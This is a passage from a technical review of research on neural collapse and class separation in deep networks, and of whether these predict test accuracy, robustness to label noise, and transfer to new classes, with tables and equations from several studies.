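Complete test collapse would make a network's features of little use for some closely related tasks. Hui and colleagues imagine merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and training a network to tell the groups apart. If its features collapse completely on new images too, all images from the same group end up at one point. A classifier that uses these features to recover the original ten classes must give every image at a point the same label, so it can be right about only one of the five classes there. Its accuracy is therefore at most 20%.

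The 20% limit applies only when collapse on the test data is complete. A network that collapses only on its training data may still give new cats and new horses different features, which a classifier could use to tell them apart. Test variance in real networks stays above zero, so the limit doesn't constrain them. The argument still shows that maximum separation isn't a sensible goal for features that people will reuse.

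To see whether a milder version of the problem occurs, Hui and colleagues trained networks on merged classes and saved them at several stages. They then used each saved network as the starting point for training on the original classes:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | fully connected, 3 hidden layers | ResNet-18 |
| Merged classes | odd and even digits | 4 vehicles and 4 animals |
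| Images for the first training | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| New images for the second training | 500 | 10,000 |
| Test images | 100 | 2,000 |

On both datasets, the saved networks with more train collapse reached lower accuracy on the original classes. The second stage retrained all the layers, because a new classifier on frozen features did much worse. This makes the result more striking, since retraining could have undone the collapse. However, the more collapsed networks had also trained for longer on the merged classes, which could harm later learning in other ways. The MNIST result is also imprecise, because each test image counts for a full percentage point.

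### Same collapse, different optimisers

Zhu and colleagues found that three optimisation methods, or optimisers, all produced collapse but notably different test accuracy. They used each one to train a ResNet-18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the training data. The optimisers were stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and LBFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss.

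In the same study, Zhu and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the optimiser makes so little difference to collapse. They used the unconstrained features model, with cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights and features. In this setting, the gradient of the loss vanishes only at fully collapsed solutions with a simplex arrangement and at saddles, where the loss still decreases in some direction. Any optimiser that escapes saddles therefore ends at a collapsed solution. Like other results from this model, the theorem does not determine how the network treats new images, which can depend on the optimiser.

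The experiment is more realistic than a network built to fail, because engineers choose between SGD and Adam in practice. But three optimisers and one architecture are too few to tell whether the degree of collapse is related to accuracy. Zhu and colleagues also used LBFGS with its default settings, and note that other variants of it might generalise better.

### Collapse under random labels

Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18s and four-layer fully connected networks of varying widths on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Wider networks made fewer training errors and collapsed further. The degree of collapse varied a great deal with the networks' capacity to memorise, but the expected test accuracy stayed at the chance level of 10%.

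Hong and Ling proved that a network with three layers can collapse on almost any training set if its first layer is wide enough. Their argument shows why the labels do not matter:

1. Give the first layer random weights, and let each neuron output zero whenever its input is negative.
2. If no two of the $N$ training inputs point in the same or opposite directions, a sufficiently wide first layer gives the $N$ examples linearly independent outputs. The required width grows at least as fast as $N\log N$.
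3. When the outputs are linearly independent, the second layer can send each training example to any point at all, including the point for whatever class its label names.

The network has the capacity to produce the collapsed arrangement, which also minimises the regularised loss in this setting. These steps don't constrain how the network represents a new input. Like the two-layer result, the theorem applies only at the minimum of the loss, but the experiments with random labels suggest that training often reaches it.

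### Partly wrong labels

Few real datasets have entirely random labels, but many have some wrong ones. In *Memorization-Dilation*, Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) studied this intermediate case with pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They picked between 2.5% and 40% of the training examples and redrew their labels at random. With two classes, half of the redrawn labels are correct by chance, so between about 1% and 20% of the labels were wrong. They trained networks with nine hidden layers of 2,048 neurons each, large enough to memorise the errors, and repeated every experiment ten times.

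For each example with a redrawn label, they measured the distance between its features and the mean features of the test images from its true class. They summed these distances to measure memorisation. A cat mislabelled as a truck adds little to the sum if the network still places it among the cats, but a lot if the network places it among the trucks.

The more a network memorised, the more widely the *test* features of each class spread out, and the lower its test accuracy was. As long as memorisation was not too large, the square root of the test trace ratio rose roughly linearly with it, with the same slope for cross-entropy and label smoothing. Label smoothing made the networks memorise less, and in nearly all cases they were also more accurate.

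Nguyen and colleagues explain the spread by the similarity of the inputs. A mislabelled cat looks like other cats, so a network that moves it far away has to respond strongly to small differences between cats. New cats show such differences too, and their features scatter as a result. To formalise this, let $d$ be the distance between the class means, $\eta$ the share of redrawn labels and $r$ the standard deviation of the correctly labelled examples around their class mean. If the network places the mislabelled members of class A at the point $u$, the model requires

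$$\eta\,\lVert\mu_A-u\rVert\le\frac{C\,r}{d},$$

where $C$ is a constant that reflects how flexible the network is. Complete memorisation puts $u$ at the mean of the other class, so that $\lVert\mu_A-u\rVert=d$. The relative spread $r/d$ must then be at least $\eta d/C$, and doubling the share of redrawn labels doubles this minimum.

The model assumes this relation rather than deriving it from how networks learn. The relation also depends on the scale of the features. Doubling all features doubles the left-hand side and leaves the right-hand side unchanged, even though the final layer can compensate to keep the predictions the same. The proof that label smoothing causes less spread relies on label smoothing producing smaller features than cross-entropy, so the measured link between memorisation and test variance is better evidence than the theorem.

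Training features are a less reliable sign of wrong labels than test features. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that memorising errors spreads the training features too, but that a network can partly reverse this by also memorising correctly labelled examples. It cannot reverse the spread this way for test images, which it has never seen. They therefore recommend studying the effects of label noise on test features.

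### Limits on any proxy from training features

Zhu and colleagues pointed out that many networks can share the same training features and still treat new images differently. Any score computed only from those features and their labels is the same for all of these networks. The problem arises in practice because collapse drives networks towards the same arrangement of features whether their labels are right or random.

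Real networks never have exactly the same separation on their training data, and the remaining differences could correlate with held-out accuracy. But training separation depends on how long a network has trained, how wide it is and how much data it has, and these need not move accuracy and separation in the same direction. A larger training set lowered separation and raised accuracy. Wider networks trained on random labels had higher separation, but their accuracy stayed at chance.

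The calculation for collapsed margins implied that any remaining information about generalisation would have to come from earlier layers, and these layers do differ between true and random labels. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tested both kinds of label in a fully connected network, a VGG and an LSTM, a type of network for sequences. The inner layers had a low effective rank with true labels, meaning roughly that they acted strongly in only a few directions, and a much higher rank with random labels. This may be because examples of a real class share structure that the inner layers can reuse, whereas randomly labelled examples have to be memorised separately. The finding fits Galanti and colleagues' earlier result that random labels delay the separation of classes to deeper layers. But like the difference in margins between true and random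 labels, this difference in rank may be too weak a signal to show which of two networks trained on correct labels generalises better.

Hui and colleagues also saw differences between layers in a small experiment on 1,000 MNIST images. In a network with three hidden layers, the last one collapsed first and furthest, and the first one collapsed least.

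## Experiments that raise or suppress class separation

Class separation and test accuracy both change during training, so they can rise together without one causing the other. For a stronger test, researchers alter the training procedure to increase or reduce class separation, keep everything else as constant as they can, and measure whether test accuracy changes too.

If an experiment raises separation sharply and accuracy stays the same, extra separation is not enough to improve accuracy. If separation falls and accuracy stays the same, the network did not need the separation it lost. If both rise, the cause remains unclear, because nobody can adjust separation on its own. A new loss function or optimiser also changes other properties of the network, any of which could have improved accuracy.

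### Nine training objectives on ImageNet

Kornblith and colleagues trained eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each of nine objectives. They tuned each objective's settings and stopping point on 50,046 images withheld from training, then measured accuracy on the separate ImageNet validation set. The objectives differ in how they treat the final layer and its scores:

| Objective | Difference from ordinary cross-entropy | Accuracy on new images | Training $R^2$ |
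|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | 77.0% | 0.349 |
| Label smoothing | gives every class a small share of the target | 77.6% | 0.420 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question | 77.9% | 0.427 |
| Dropout | randomly removes penultimate features | 77.5% | 0.461 |
| Logit normalisation | fixes the length of the vector of class scores | 77.8% | 0.517 |
| Extra weight penalty | penalises large final-layer weights more strongly | 77.7% | 0.572 |
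| Logit penalty | penalises large class scores | 77.7% | 0.601 |
| Cosine softmax | scores each class by cosine similarity | 77.9% | 0.641 |
| Squared error | trains each score towards a fixed value | 77.2% | 0.845 |

All eight alternatives raised the separation index $R^2$, and all but squared error improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that lower within-class variance can explain the gains. They found the same pattern with a second architecture, Inception v3.

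However, the amount of separation is only weakly related to the size of the gain. Of the 36 pairs of objectives, 20 have the same order by $R^2$ as by accuracy, 14 have opposite orders, and two are tied in accuracy, so Kendall's τ is about 0.17. The positive correlation depends on ordinary cross-entropy, which has the lowest $R^2$ and the lowest accuracy. Among the other eight objectives, τ is about −0.07. Squared error has by far the highest $R^2$ but the second-lowest accuracy, while sigmoid cross-entropy has the third-lowest $R^2$ but is tied for the highest accuracy.

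$R^2$ tracks the generalisation gap better, with a τ of about −0.6 across the nine objectives. Training accuracy was 93.6% with cross-entropy and between 91.6% and 93.6% with the alternatives. The gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new images was 16.6 points for cross-entropy, 14.6 for cosine softmax and 14.5 for squared error. But the gap also shrinks when training accuracy falls, and this accounts for most of the change with squared error. Its gap was about 2.2 points smaller than that of cross-entropy, but its accuracy on new images was only 0.2 points higher.

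The objectives also affected more than class separation. With cross-entropy, 92.8% of the penultimate-layer features were non-zero, compared with less than 25% for logit normalisation, cosine softmax and squared error. Combining two of the alternative objectives gave no meaningful improvement over the best single one, which suggests that they work in similar ways. The shared mechanism could be separation or something that accompanies it.

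Kornblith and colleagues also tracked one network per objective during training. With cross-entropy, class separation on the training images peaked at the 32nd pass through the data and then fell, but accuracy on withheld images was highest at the end of the run. Stopping that network when separation peaked would therefore have been too early. With the other objectives, separation on the training images was highest at the end. Separation on the validation images mostly peaked before accuracy did.

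### One setting that changes separation

Cosine softmax allows a cleaner experiment, because a single number strongly affects how far the classes separate. The score of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\cos(w_c,h)}{T}+b_c,$$

where $T$ is called the temperature. A cosine can't exceed 1, so at a high temperature the network can only give a confident prediction if the features point much more towards the correct class's weight vector than towards the others. Suppose all biases are equal and the 999 wrong classes all have the same cosine. To give the correct class a probability of 90%, its cosine must exceed theirs by $T\log(9\times999)$, or about $9.1T$. That is 0.09 at a temperature of 0.01, but 0.73 at 0.08. Higher temperatures therefore push the classes apart.

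Kornblith and colleagues trained networks at eight temperatures. The last column is the average accuracy of linear probes on eight other image datasets:

| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Training $R^2$ | Average accuracy on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 76.0% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 74.9% |
| 0.03 | 77.5% | 0.475 | 72.5% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 69.7% |
| 0.05 | 77.6% | 0.634 | 67.0% |
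| 0.06 | 77.5% | 0.693 | 64.2% |
| 0.07 | 77.5% | 0.738 | 61.6% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 58.9% |

Accuracy on ImageNet rises with class separation ($R^2$) up to a temperature of 0.03, then hardly changes. Between temperatures of 0.05 and 0.08, $R^2$ rises from 0.634 to 0.770, but accuracy stays between 77.5% and 77.6%. An engineer could use $R^2$ to reject the least separated networks in this series, but not to choose among the rest.

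Even this experiment does not isolate separation completely, because the temperature also changes the size of the gradients. Training was unstable below 0.05 until Kornblith and colleagues rescaled the loss, so the low accuracy at 0.01 could have a cause other than weak separation. The flat part of the series is easier to interpret, since a large increase in separation brought no benefit there.

### Better accuracy without more separation

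Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its images. Kornblith and colleagues used AutoAugment, a set of alterations that an automatic search had selected, with four of their objectives:

| Objective | Accuracy, standard augmentation | Accuracy, AutoAugment | $R^2$, standard augmentation | $R^2$, AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 77.7% | 0.349 | 0.353 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 78.5% | 0.427 | 0.432 |
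| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 78.3% | 0.601 | 0.595 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 78.3% | 0.641 | 0.632 |

AutoAugment raised accuracy with all four objectives, while $R^2$, the measure of class separation, changed by less than 0.01 and fell in two cases. With cross-entropy, AutoAugment improved accuracy slightly more than label smoothing did, but it raised $R^2$ by only 0.004, compared with 0.071 for label smoothing. Networks can generalise better without separating their training classes further, and $R^2$ would not reflect this improvement.

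### Reversal on new classes

The objectives that separated the ImageNet classes best produced the worst features for other tasks. Kornblith and colleagues froze each network and trained linear probes on its features for eight datasets, including foods, birds, cars, pets and flowers. Spearman's rank correlation between $R^2$ and average probe accuracy was −0.93. On a dataset of 196 car models, probe accuracy was 60.3% with cross-entropy, 36.7% with cosine softmax and 15.3% with squared error. Nearest-neighbour classification gave similar results. Even on chest X-rays, which look very different from ImageNet photographs, cross-entropy features were significantly better than all the others for four of five conditions and tied for best on the fifth.

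The temperature series shows the same reversal. The network trained at temperature 0.01 was the worst on ImageNet but had the best features for nearly all the other datasets. Its features still preserved differences between images of the same ImageNet class, which could be useful for other tasks.

Separation did help when a classifier had to relearn the *original* classes. Kornblith and colleagues discarded the final layers and trained new ones on 40,000 validation images (40 per class). When tested on 10,000 other images, features learned with cross-entropy performed worst, and better-separated features performed substantially better. This fits the few-shot theory, in which a wide spread within classes makes their means harder to estimate from a few examples. Kornblith and colleagues describe highly separated features as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training examples.

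The pets dataset supports this explanation. It covers 37 breeds of cats and dogs, 25 of which are also ImageNet classes. Slightly more separation than cross-entropy provides helped on this dataset. Probe accuracy was 92.0% with cross-entropy and 92.9% with label smoothing, but only 84.7% with squared error.

When Kornblith and colleagues retrained the whole network on each new task, the differences between objectives almost disappeared, with average accuracy between 85.1% and 86.4% for all nine. This is probably because the objectives affected mainly the last third of the network, which retraining changes most. High separation therefore lowers accuracy on new tasks far more when the features are frozen than when the whole network is retrained.

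Kornblith and colleagues experimented with moderately large networks and ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They note that a larger dataset with more varied classes might overlap with more of the tasks a network is later used for, in which case class separation could help instead of harm.

### Clustering before generalisation

Raising class separation can show whether more of it helps, but researchers have to suppress it to find out whether a network needs it. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, after studying grokking, in which a network fits its training set perfectly but performs poorly on new examples for a long time before it suddenly generalises. Fitting the training set and generalising usually overlap, but grokking separates them in time, so researchers can see which of the two a change in the features accompanies.

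Han and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. They trained it on half of the possible sums for a million steps. To measure clustering, they summed a version of the CDNV over all pairs of classes in the training examples. This measure began to fall while the network was still memorising, so the classes had started to tighten before the network generalised. It then fell sharply when accuracy on new sums rose.

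The start of clustering was therefore not a sufficient sign of generalisation. But clustering could still help cause generalisation, since a cause can precede its effect. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) takes the opposite position to Han and colleagues and explains grokking through collapse. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the features of training examples tighten first and those of new inputs follow later. Accuracy on new inputs would then improve only when their features begin to cluster around the correct class means. Testing this would require tracking separation on held-out sums, whereas Han and colleagues measured it on the training examples.

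### Relative flatness

Han and colleagues propose that flatness, rather than collapse, is what matters for generalisation. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss. Ordinary measures of flatness change when a network rescales its features and compensates in the final layer, although its predictions stay the same. Relative flatness corrects for this by including the weights themselves:

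$$\kappa=\sum_{c,c'}\langle w_c,w_{c'}\rangle\operatorname{Tr}(H_{c,c'}).$$

Here $w_c$ is the final layer's weight vector for class $c$, and $H_{c,c'}$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to $w_c$ and $w_{c'}$. Despite the name, a *low* value of $\kappa$ means a flat solution.

To compute it in large networks, Han and colleagues used a simpler upper bound for cross-entropy. For one example with features $h$ and predicted probabilities $p_c$, it is

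$$\lVert W\rVert^2\,\lVert h\rVert^2\Big(1-\sum_c p_c^2\Big).$$

The last factor measures how uncertain the prediction is. With two classes, it is 0.5 if both have probability 50%, about 0.02 if one has 99%, and about 0.0002 if one has 99.99%. So a network can become flat by assigning higher probability to its training labels, as long as its weights and features don't grow too quickly.

This also explains why collapse and flatness often appear together. Han and colleagues proved that collapse leads to flatness in three steps:

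1. After full collapse, each weight vector is a multiple $\lambda$ of its centred class mean. If those means have length $M$, the correct class's score exceeds every other score by $\lambda M^2K/(K-1)$.
2. The probability of each wrong class then shrinks exponentially as $\lambda$ grows.
3. The curvature of the loss shrinks with those probabilities, while the squared length of the weights grows only as $\lambda^2$.

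For large $\lambda$, this gives approximately

$$\kappa\le\lambda^2K^3M^4e^{-\lambda M^2K/(K-1)}.$$

With ten classes and $M=1$, the limit is about 1.5 at $\lambda=10$ and 0.00009 at $\lambda=20$.

Collapse alone doesn't imply flatness, because $\lambda$ may be small. Han and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that further training with cross-entropy raises $\lambda$. Their proof doesn't use any relation between the labels and the inputs, so it also applies to a network that has collapsed on random labels. Such a network can be very flat and still perform at chance on new data.

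Han and colleagues accept that flatness can predict generalisation only if the training features also represent the full distribution well and small movements in feature space do not change the correct label. The first condition again presupposes much of what an engineer would use a training-set measure to find out. In their grokking runs, the features' estimated representativeness improved only as accuracy on new sums began to rise.

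### A penalty on clustering

To test whether networks need collapse, Han and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the loss

$$\text{cross-entropy}-0.001\times\text{clustering measure}.$$

The clustering measure is high when classes are loosely clustered, so subtracting it from the loss rewards spread within classes and small distances between class means. After a brief drop, the measure rose throughout training, and the angles between class means moved away from the simplex arrangement. Training accuracy, validation accuracy and relative flatness stayed at the level of an ordinary network. The results are averages over three runs.

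This is direct evidence that a network can generalise equally well when its training classes are much less tightly clustered, at least as measured by CDNV. Ranking the two networks by CDNV would have wrongly suggested that they differed in accuracy.

It is weaker evidence that the network did not need separation of any kind, because the penalised network could have raised its CDNV by spreading its features in directions that the final layer ignores, as in the stretched four-point example. A measure restricted to the lines between class means, such as the directional CDNV, would help to show whether it did.

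Han and colleagues used no data augmentation and a version of ResNet-18 designed for larger images, so validation accuracy was only about 78%. With augmentation and a version adapted to CIFAR-10, accuracy reached 94%, but the same penalty no longer raised the clustering measure. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a network could reach 94% without tightly clustered classes.

The penalty had almost no effect at strengths below 0.001, and at 0.01 training became unstable, with accuracy falling to about 10% around the 70th pass through the data. The evidence that collapse is unnecessary therefore comes from one penalty strength on one dataset.

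### A penalty on flatness

Han and colleagues then discouraged flatness by subtracting a multiple of $\kappa$ from the loss. All four networks still reached or approached 100% training accuracy, but they did worse on new data:

| Network | Data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, flatness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | about 78% | about 60% |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet-100, photographs in 100 classes | about 42% | about 38% |
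| TinyBERT | SST-5, film reviews rated on five levels | about 44% | about 38% |
| DistilGPT2 | SST-5 | about 45% | about 37% |

When they removed the penalty partway through training, accuracy recovered to roughly the ordinary level, which resembles grokking. But at that point they also raised the learning rate, introduced a schedule for lowering it and added weight decay, so the recovery can't be attributed to the return of flatness alone.

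Han and colleagues call flatness "necessary" in their title but "potentially necessary" in their abstract. The weaker wording fits the evidence better. On CIFAR-10, a penalty one-tenth as strong kept $\kappa$ high but left accuracy only slightly below 78%. They conclude that a network can reach a sharp solution without a significant loss of performance. If this network generalised almost as well as a flat one, flatness on their measure was not strictly necessary for generalisation, even at this modest baseline.

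The penalty may also have harmed accuracy by forcing the networks to make very uncertain predictions, which could damage learning regardless of sharpness. To keep training stable, Han and colleagues set the length of the feature vectors to 1 and capped $\lVert W\rVert$ at 50 for CIFAR-10 and 150 for ImageNet-100. The uncertainty factor can't exceed $1-1/K$, so the highest possible $\kappa$ was 2,250 for CIFAR-10 and 22,275 for ImageNet-100. Just before they removed the penalty, $\kappa$ was about 2,210 and 22,213, close to the greatest uncertainty the measure allows, although the networks classified nearly all their training images correctly.

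The comparison between the two penalties is also uneven, and each conclusion depends partly on the penalty's strength. The clustering penalty left accuracy unchanged in the runs that Han and colleagues emphasise, but destabilised training when it was ten times stronger. The flatness penalty lowered accuracy at their chosen strength, but hardly affected it when ten times weaker.

### Magnitude potential

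Other measures of class structure can remain steady when the clustering penalty takes effect. Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, measure how well a set of points covers a given location. They define the similarity of two points at distance $d$ as $e^{-td}$, where $t$ sets the scale, and choose a weight $a_j$ for each point $x_j$ in the set $X$ so that the weighted similarities add up to 1 at every point of the set. The magnitude potential at any location $z$ is then

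$$\rho(z,X)=\sum_j a_j e^{-t\,d(z,x_j)}.$$

Points in a dense cluster share their weight, so a large cluster doesn't dominate a small one. Torkamani and colleagues test whether an example sits among its own class by dividing its potential with respect to that class by its potential with respect to the whole dataset, leaving the example out of both.

Suppose there are two classes with one point each, and $t$ is 1. If a new example is 1 away from its own class and 3 away from the other, the ratio is about 0.90. If the distances are reversed, it is about 0.12. A low ratio means an example is closer to other classes than to its own.

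On CIFAR-100, the ratio had a rank correlation of up to −0.76 with each training image's memorisation score, which is the drop in a network's chance of classifying the image correctly when that image is missing from the training set. The network's margins had a correlation of −0.66 with the same score. Both measures therefore contain information about individual images, but predicting memorisation is a different task from ranking networks by test accuracy.

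Torkamani and colleagues then compared a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained using Han and colleagues' clustering penalty. The average ratio followed almost the same course in both networks. They interpret this as evidence that the ratio captures the structure behind generalisation whether or not collapse occurs.

The result is consistent with the penalty adding mostly harmless spread. Torkamani and colleagues computed distances between the vectors of class scores, not between penultimate features. Spread that the final layer removes doesn't affect those scores, so it can change the CDNV of the features without changing the ratio. But they reported no accuracy for the penalised network, which was trained on 40,000 images while the ordinary one was trained on 50,000. The similarity of the two curves could also mean that the ratio is insensitive to the differences between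 these networks.

In a grokking experiment with addition modulo 37, the average ratio on training examples rose before accuracy on new sums did. Torkamani and colleagues present this as an early indicator of generalisation. Han and colleagues observed a similar order with clustering, but took it as a reason to doubt that collapse drives generalisation. The timing is compatible with both readings. An early signal can help predict that a network is about to generalise, provided it doesn't also appear in networks that never do, which runs with random labels would test.

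### Changing the optimiser

The choice of optimiser affects collapse, as does an artificial penalty on clustering. In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained about 3,900 networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, optimiser, learning rate, momentum and weight decay. They conclude that collapse emerges with SGD and Adam but not with AdamW, which is nearly identical to Adam.

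Adam and AdamW differ in how they apply weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step. Adam divides the gradient for each weight by the typical size of its recent gradients. With what Zhao and colleagues call coupled decay, Adam adds the decay term to the gradient before this division. AdamW shrinks the weights separately, which is called decoupled decay.

To analyse the effect, Zhao and colleagues tracked the sum of the class weight vectors. After full collapse this sum is zero, like the sum of the centred class means. With SGD and cross-entropy, the loss gradients for the class weight vectors always add up to zero, because the predicted and target probabilities each add up to 1. The loss gradients therefore leave the sum unchanged, while weight decay shrinks it exponentially towards zero.

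Zhao and colleagues analysed a simplified form of AdamW that uses only the sign of each gradient, with the features fixed in a collapsed arrangement. For each feature, one class's weight moves in one direction and the other $K-1$ move in the opposite direction, each by the same amount. The steps no longer cancel, and with decoupled decay of strength $\lambda$, each entry of the sum of the weights across classes settles at a size of $(K-2)/\lambda$ instead of zero. With coupled decay, the decay term can eventually reverse some of the signs, and the sum can return to zero if the learning rate falls suitably.

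This measure says little about separation between the features, since a shared offset in the class weights changes the sum but no prediction. In the runs where each optimiser brought the weights closest to the class means, the final values were:

| Optimiser | Trace ratio of the features | Distance of class means from a simplex | Mismatch between weights and means |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, coupled decay | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
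| SGD, decoupled decay | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

AdamW's features were at least as tightly clustered as those of the other optimisers, and its class means were the closest to a simplex. Only its weights were poorly aligned, a pattern Zhao and colleagues call partial neural collapse. In another comparison, with the same settings for both optimisers, the trace ratio was 0.04 for Adam and 0.20 for AdamW, so AdamW can also produce looser classes. But "AdamW prevents collapse" is true only if collapse includes the alignment of the weights.

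The experiment most relevant to generalisation blends the two optimisers. Zhao and colleagues kept the total weight decay at 0.0005 and moved it in steps from fully decoupled to fully coupled. As the coupled share grew, the class means came closer to a simplex and the weights aligned better with them, but validation accuracy barely changed. Accuracy had little room to improve because the experiment used MNIST, on which most networks already make very few errors. In a smaller set of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, AdamW gave the highest test accuracy, 83.7%.

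Weight decay itself had a much larger effect on separation. A network trained on Fashion-MNIST with SGD and no weight decay still had a trace ratio of about 0.2 after 2,000 passes through the data. The best run with weight decay reached about 0.02 after 200 passes. Han and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks without weight decay, so even their ordinary network may have collapsed only partly, and their comparison may be between moderate and weak clustering rather than full collapse and none.

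### Feature learning and useful features

Göring, London and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, that how much a network changes its features during training is decoupled from how useful those changes are. They measure usefulness by subtracting the trained network's test error from that of a simplified version of the network, which is linear in its weights and so keeps its initial features. A large difference means that the trained network has learned features that help on new data.

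One of Göring and colleagues' measures of how strongly a network has learned features resembles a measure of collapse. It counts how many of the main directions of variation in the penultimate layer's features are needed to account for 95% of the network's output. A small number means the network relies on a few strong directions, as a collapsed network does. The researchers compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on shuffled ones, using CIFAR-10 and a family of artificial functions. The results were similar for both kinds of label, although only the networks trained on true labels could generalise.

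A second measure, based on how far the network departs from its initial linear approximation, depended on the scale of the network's output, which had little effect on generalisation. On the artificial functions, with enough data, the measure was higher for true labels than for shuffled ones. But when Göring and colleagues multiplied the output by 100 during training, this difference vanished while test error hardly changed.

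These experiments support the claim that strong feature learning is not sufficient for good features. They don't justify the stronger word "decoupled", because comparisons with random labels can't show whether a measure ranks networks trained on true labels by how well they generalise. In the temperature series of Kornblith and colleagues, for example, accuracy rose with separation and then levelled off.

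Göring and colleagues found a more informative pattern in the first layer. They measured how much of a hidden dimension each feature takes up. When the network was trained on 20,000 true examples of an artificial function, a few important input features took up space in the first layer and the rest took up almost none. This pattern did not appear with shuffled labels. In the last layer, the network trained on shuffled labels looked more selective than the one trained on true labels, although its test loss was 6.4, compared with 0.0000002. The first-layer pattern is hard to use in practice because it requires knowing which input features matter.

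## Predicting performance on new classes

Studies seem to contradict each other about whether class separation helps transfer. Kornblith and colleagues found that ImageNet networks with better-separated classes tended to have lower accuracy on other datasets, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Galanti and colleagues, by contrast, use neural collapse to explain why transfer works. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* that networks with more collapsed features transferred better.

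Most of the conflict arises because these studies measure separation on different classes. Kornblith and colleagues measured it on the source classes, which the network was trained on, while Li and colleagues obtained their positive result on the target classes, which are new to the network. A network can separate one set well and the other badly. For example, if it maps dogs of every breed to the same point, it may separate dogs from cats but can't separate one breed from another.

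An engineer can measure how well the source classes are separated before anyone has chosen a target task, but needs labelled examples of the target classes to measure their separation.

### From many source classes to new ones

Galanti and colleagues treat each class as if it were a single data point. A network that has learned from enough cats can recognise a new cat, and they argue that a network that has learned to compress enough classes should also compress a new one. They assume that the source and target classes are random draws from one population of classes. With high probability, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

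$$V_{\text{target}}\;\le\;V_{\text{source}}+\frac{C}{\sqrt{l}}.$$

$V_{\text{source}}$ is the average CDNV over pairs of source classes, $V_{\text{target}}$ is the expected CDNV of two new classes, and $l$ is the number of source classes. Both CDNVs are defined over the full distribution of inputs, so the earlier bound is also needed to go from training images to new images of the source classes. Increasing $l$ from 5 to 60 divides the last term by about 3.5.

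The weak point is $C$, which grows at least as fast as $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between the means of any two classes in the population, including classes the network has never seen. If the network gives two similar dog breeds almost the same mean, $C$ becomes very large. The theorem therefore assumes part of what it is meant to explain, which is that the features keep new classes apart. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this. The theorem doesn't conflict with the results of Kornblith and colleagues, because 196 car models are not a random sample of the kinds of class in ImageNet.

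Galanti and colleagues trained convolutional networks on between 5 and 60 randomly chosen classes from four image datasets. They then froze the features and fitted a linear classifier to a few examples of each of five new classes. With more source classes, the CDNV of the *target* classes fell and few-shot accuracy rose, as the theory predicts. But the CDNV of the *source* classes tended to rise, because 60 classes are harder to tell apart than five. Ranking these networks by source separation would therefore tend to put them in the wrong order, as it did for Kornblith and colleagues.

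Some of their results also suggest that training for too long on the source classes can lower accuracy on new classes. On Mini-ImageNet, a few-shot benchmark made from ImageNet classes, accuracy with five examples per class was 72.4% at the end of a run with a falling learning rate, and 74.7% when they picked a network from the first 60 passes by its accuracy on new images of the source classes. On FC-100, a similar benchmark made from CIFAR-100, the figures were 54.1% and 56.9%. They did this to avoid overfitting to the source data and classes, but did not compare how well the networks separated classes, so the gain may have nothing to do with collapse.

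The follow-up paper, *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, removes assumptions about the features that the same researchers had come to see as hard to justify. It follows the few-shot error, meaning the error of a nearest-mean classifier that estimates each mean from a few examples, instead of the CDNV. The argument has three steps:

1. A low CDNV on the training set implies a low few-shot error there.
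2. The few-shot error on the training set limits the few-shot error on new images of the source classes.
3. The average few-shot error between source classes limits the expected error between new classes.

The third step still requires the classes to be random draws from one population, and the paper describes its bounds as typically loose. It also cites experiments by Goldblum and colleagues in which training methods that encouraged tight clusters *improved* few-shot accuracy. Tight clusters help on few-shot benchmarks because their means are easier to estimate from five examples. Kornblith and colleagues trained their probes on whole training sets, so tight clusters were less useful and missing detail did more harm.

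### Separation of the target classes

Li and colleagues froze the network and computed the trace ratio on labelled examples of the target classes. They call these examples downstream training data because a linear probe is trained on them. The features were learned without these examples, so the trace ratio measures class separation on data held out from feature training.

In one experiment, ResNet-50s were trained on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of data augmentation or adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the network. The lower a network's trace ratio on CIFAR-10, the higher its probe accuracy on CIFAR-10, aircraft, textures and pets, and the relation was almost linear. Publicly available ImageNet networks showed the same pattern, as did the layers within a single network, where the layer with the lowest trace ratio gave the best features regardless of its depth.

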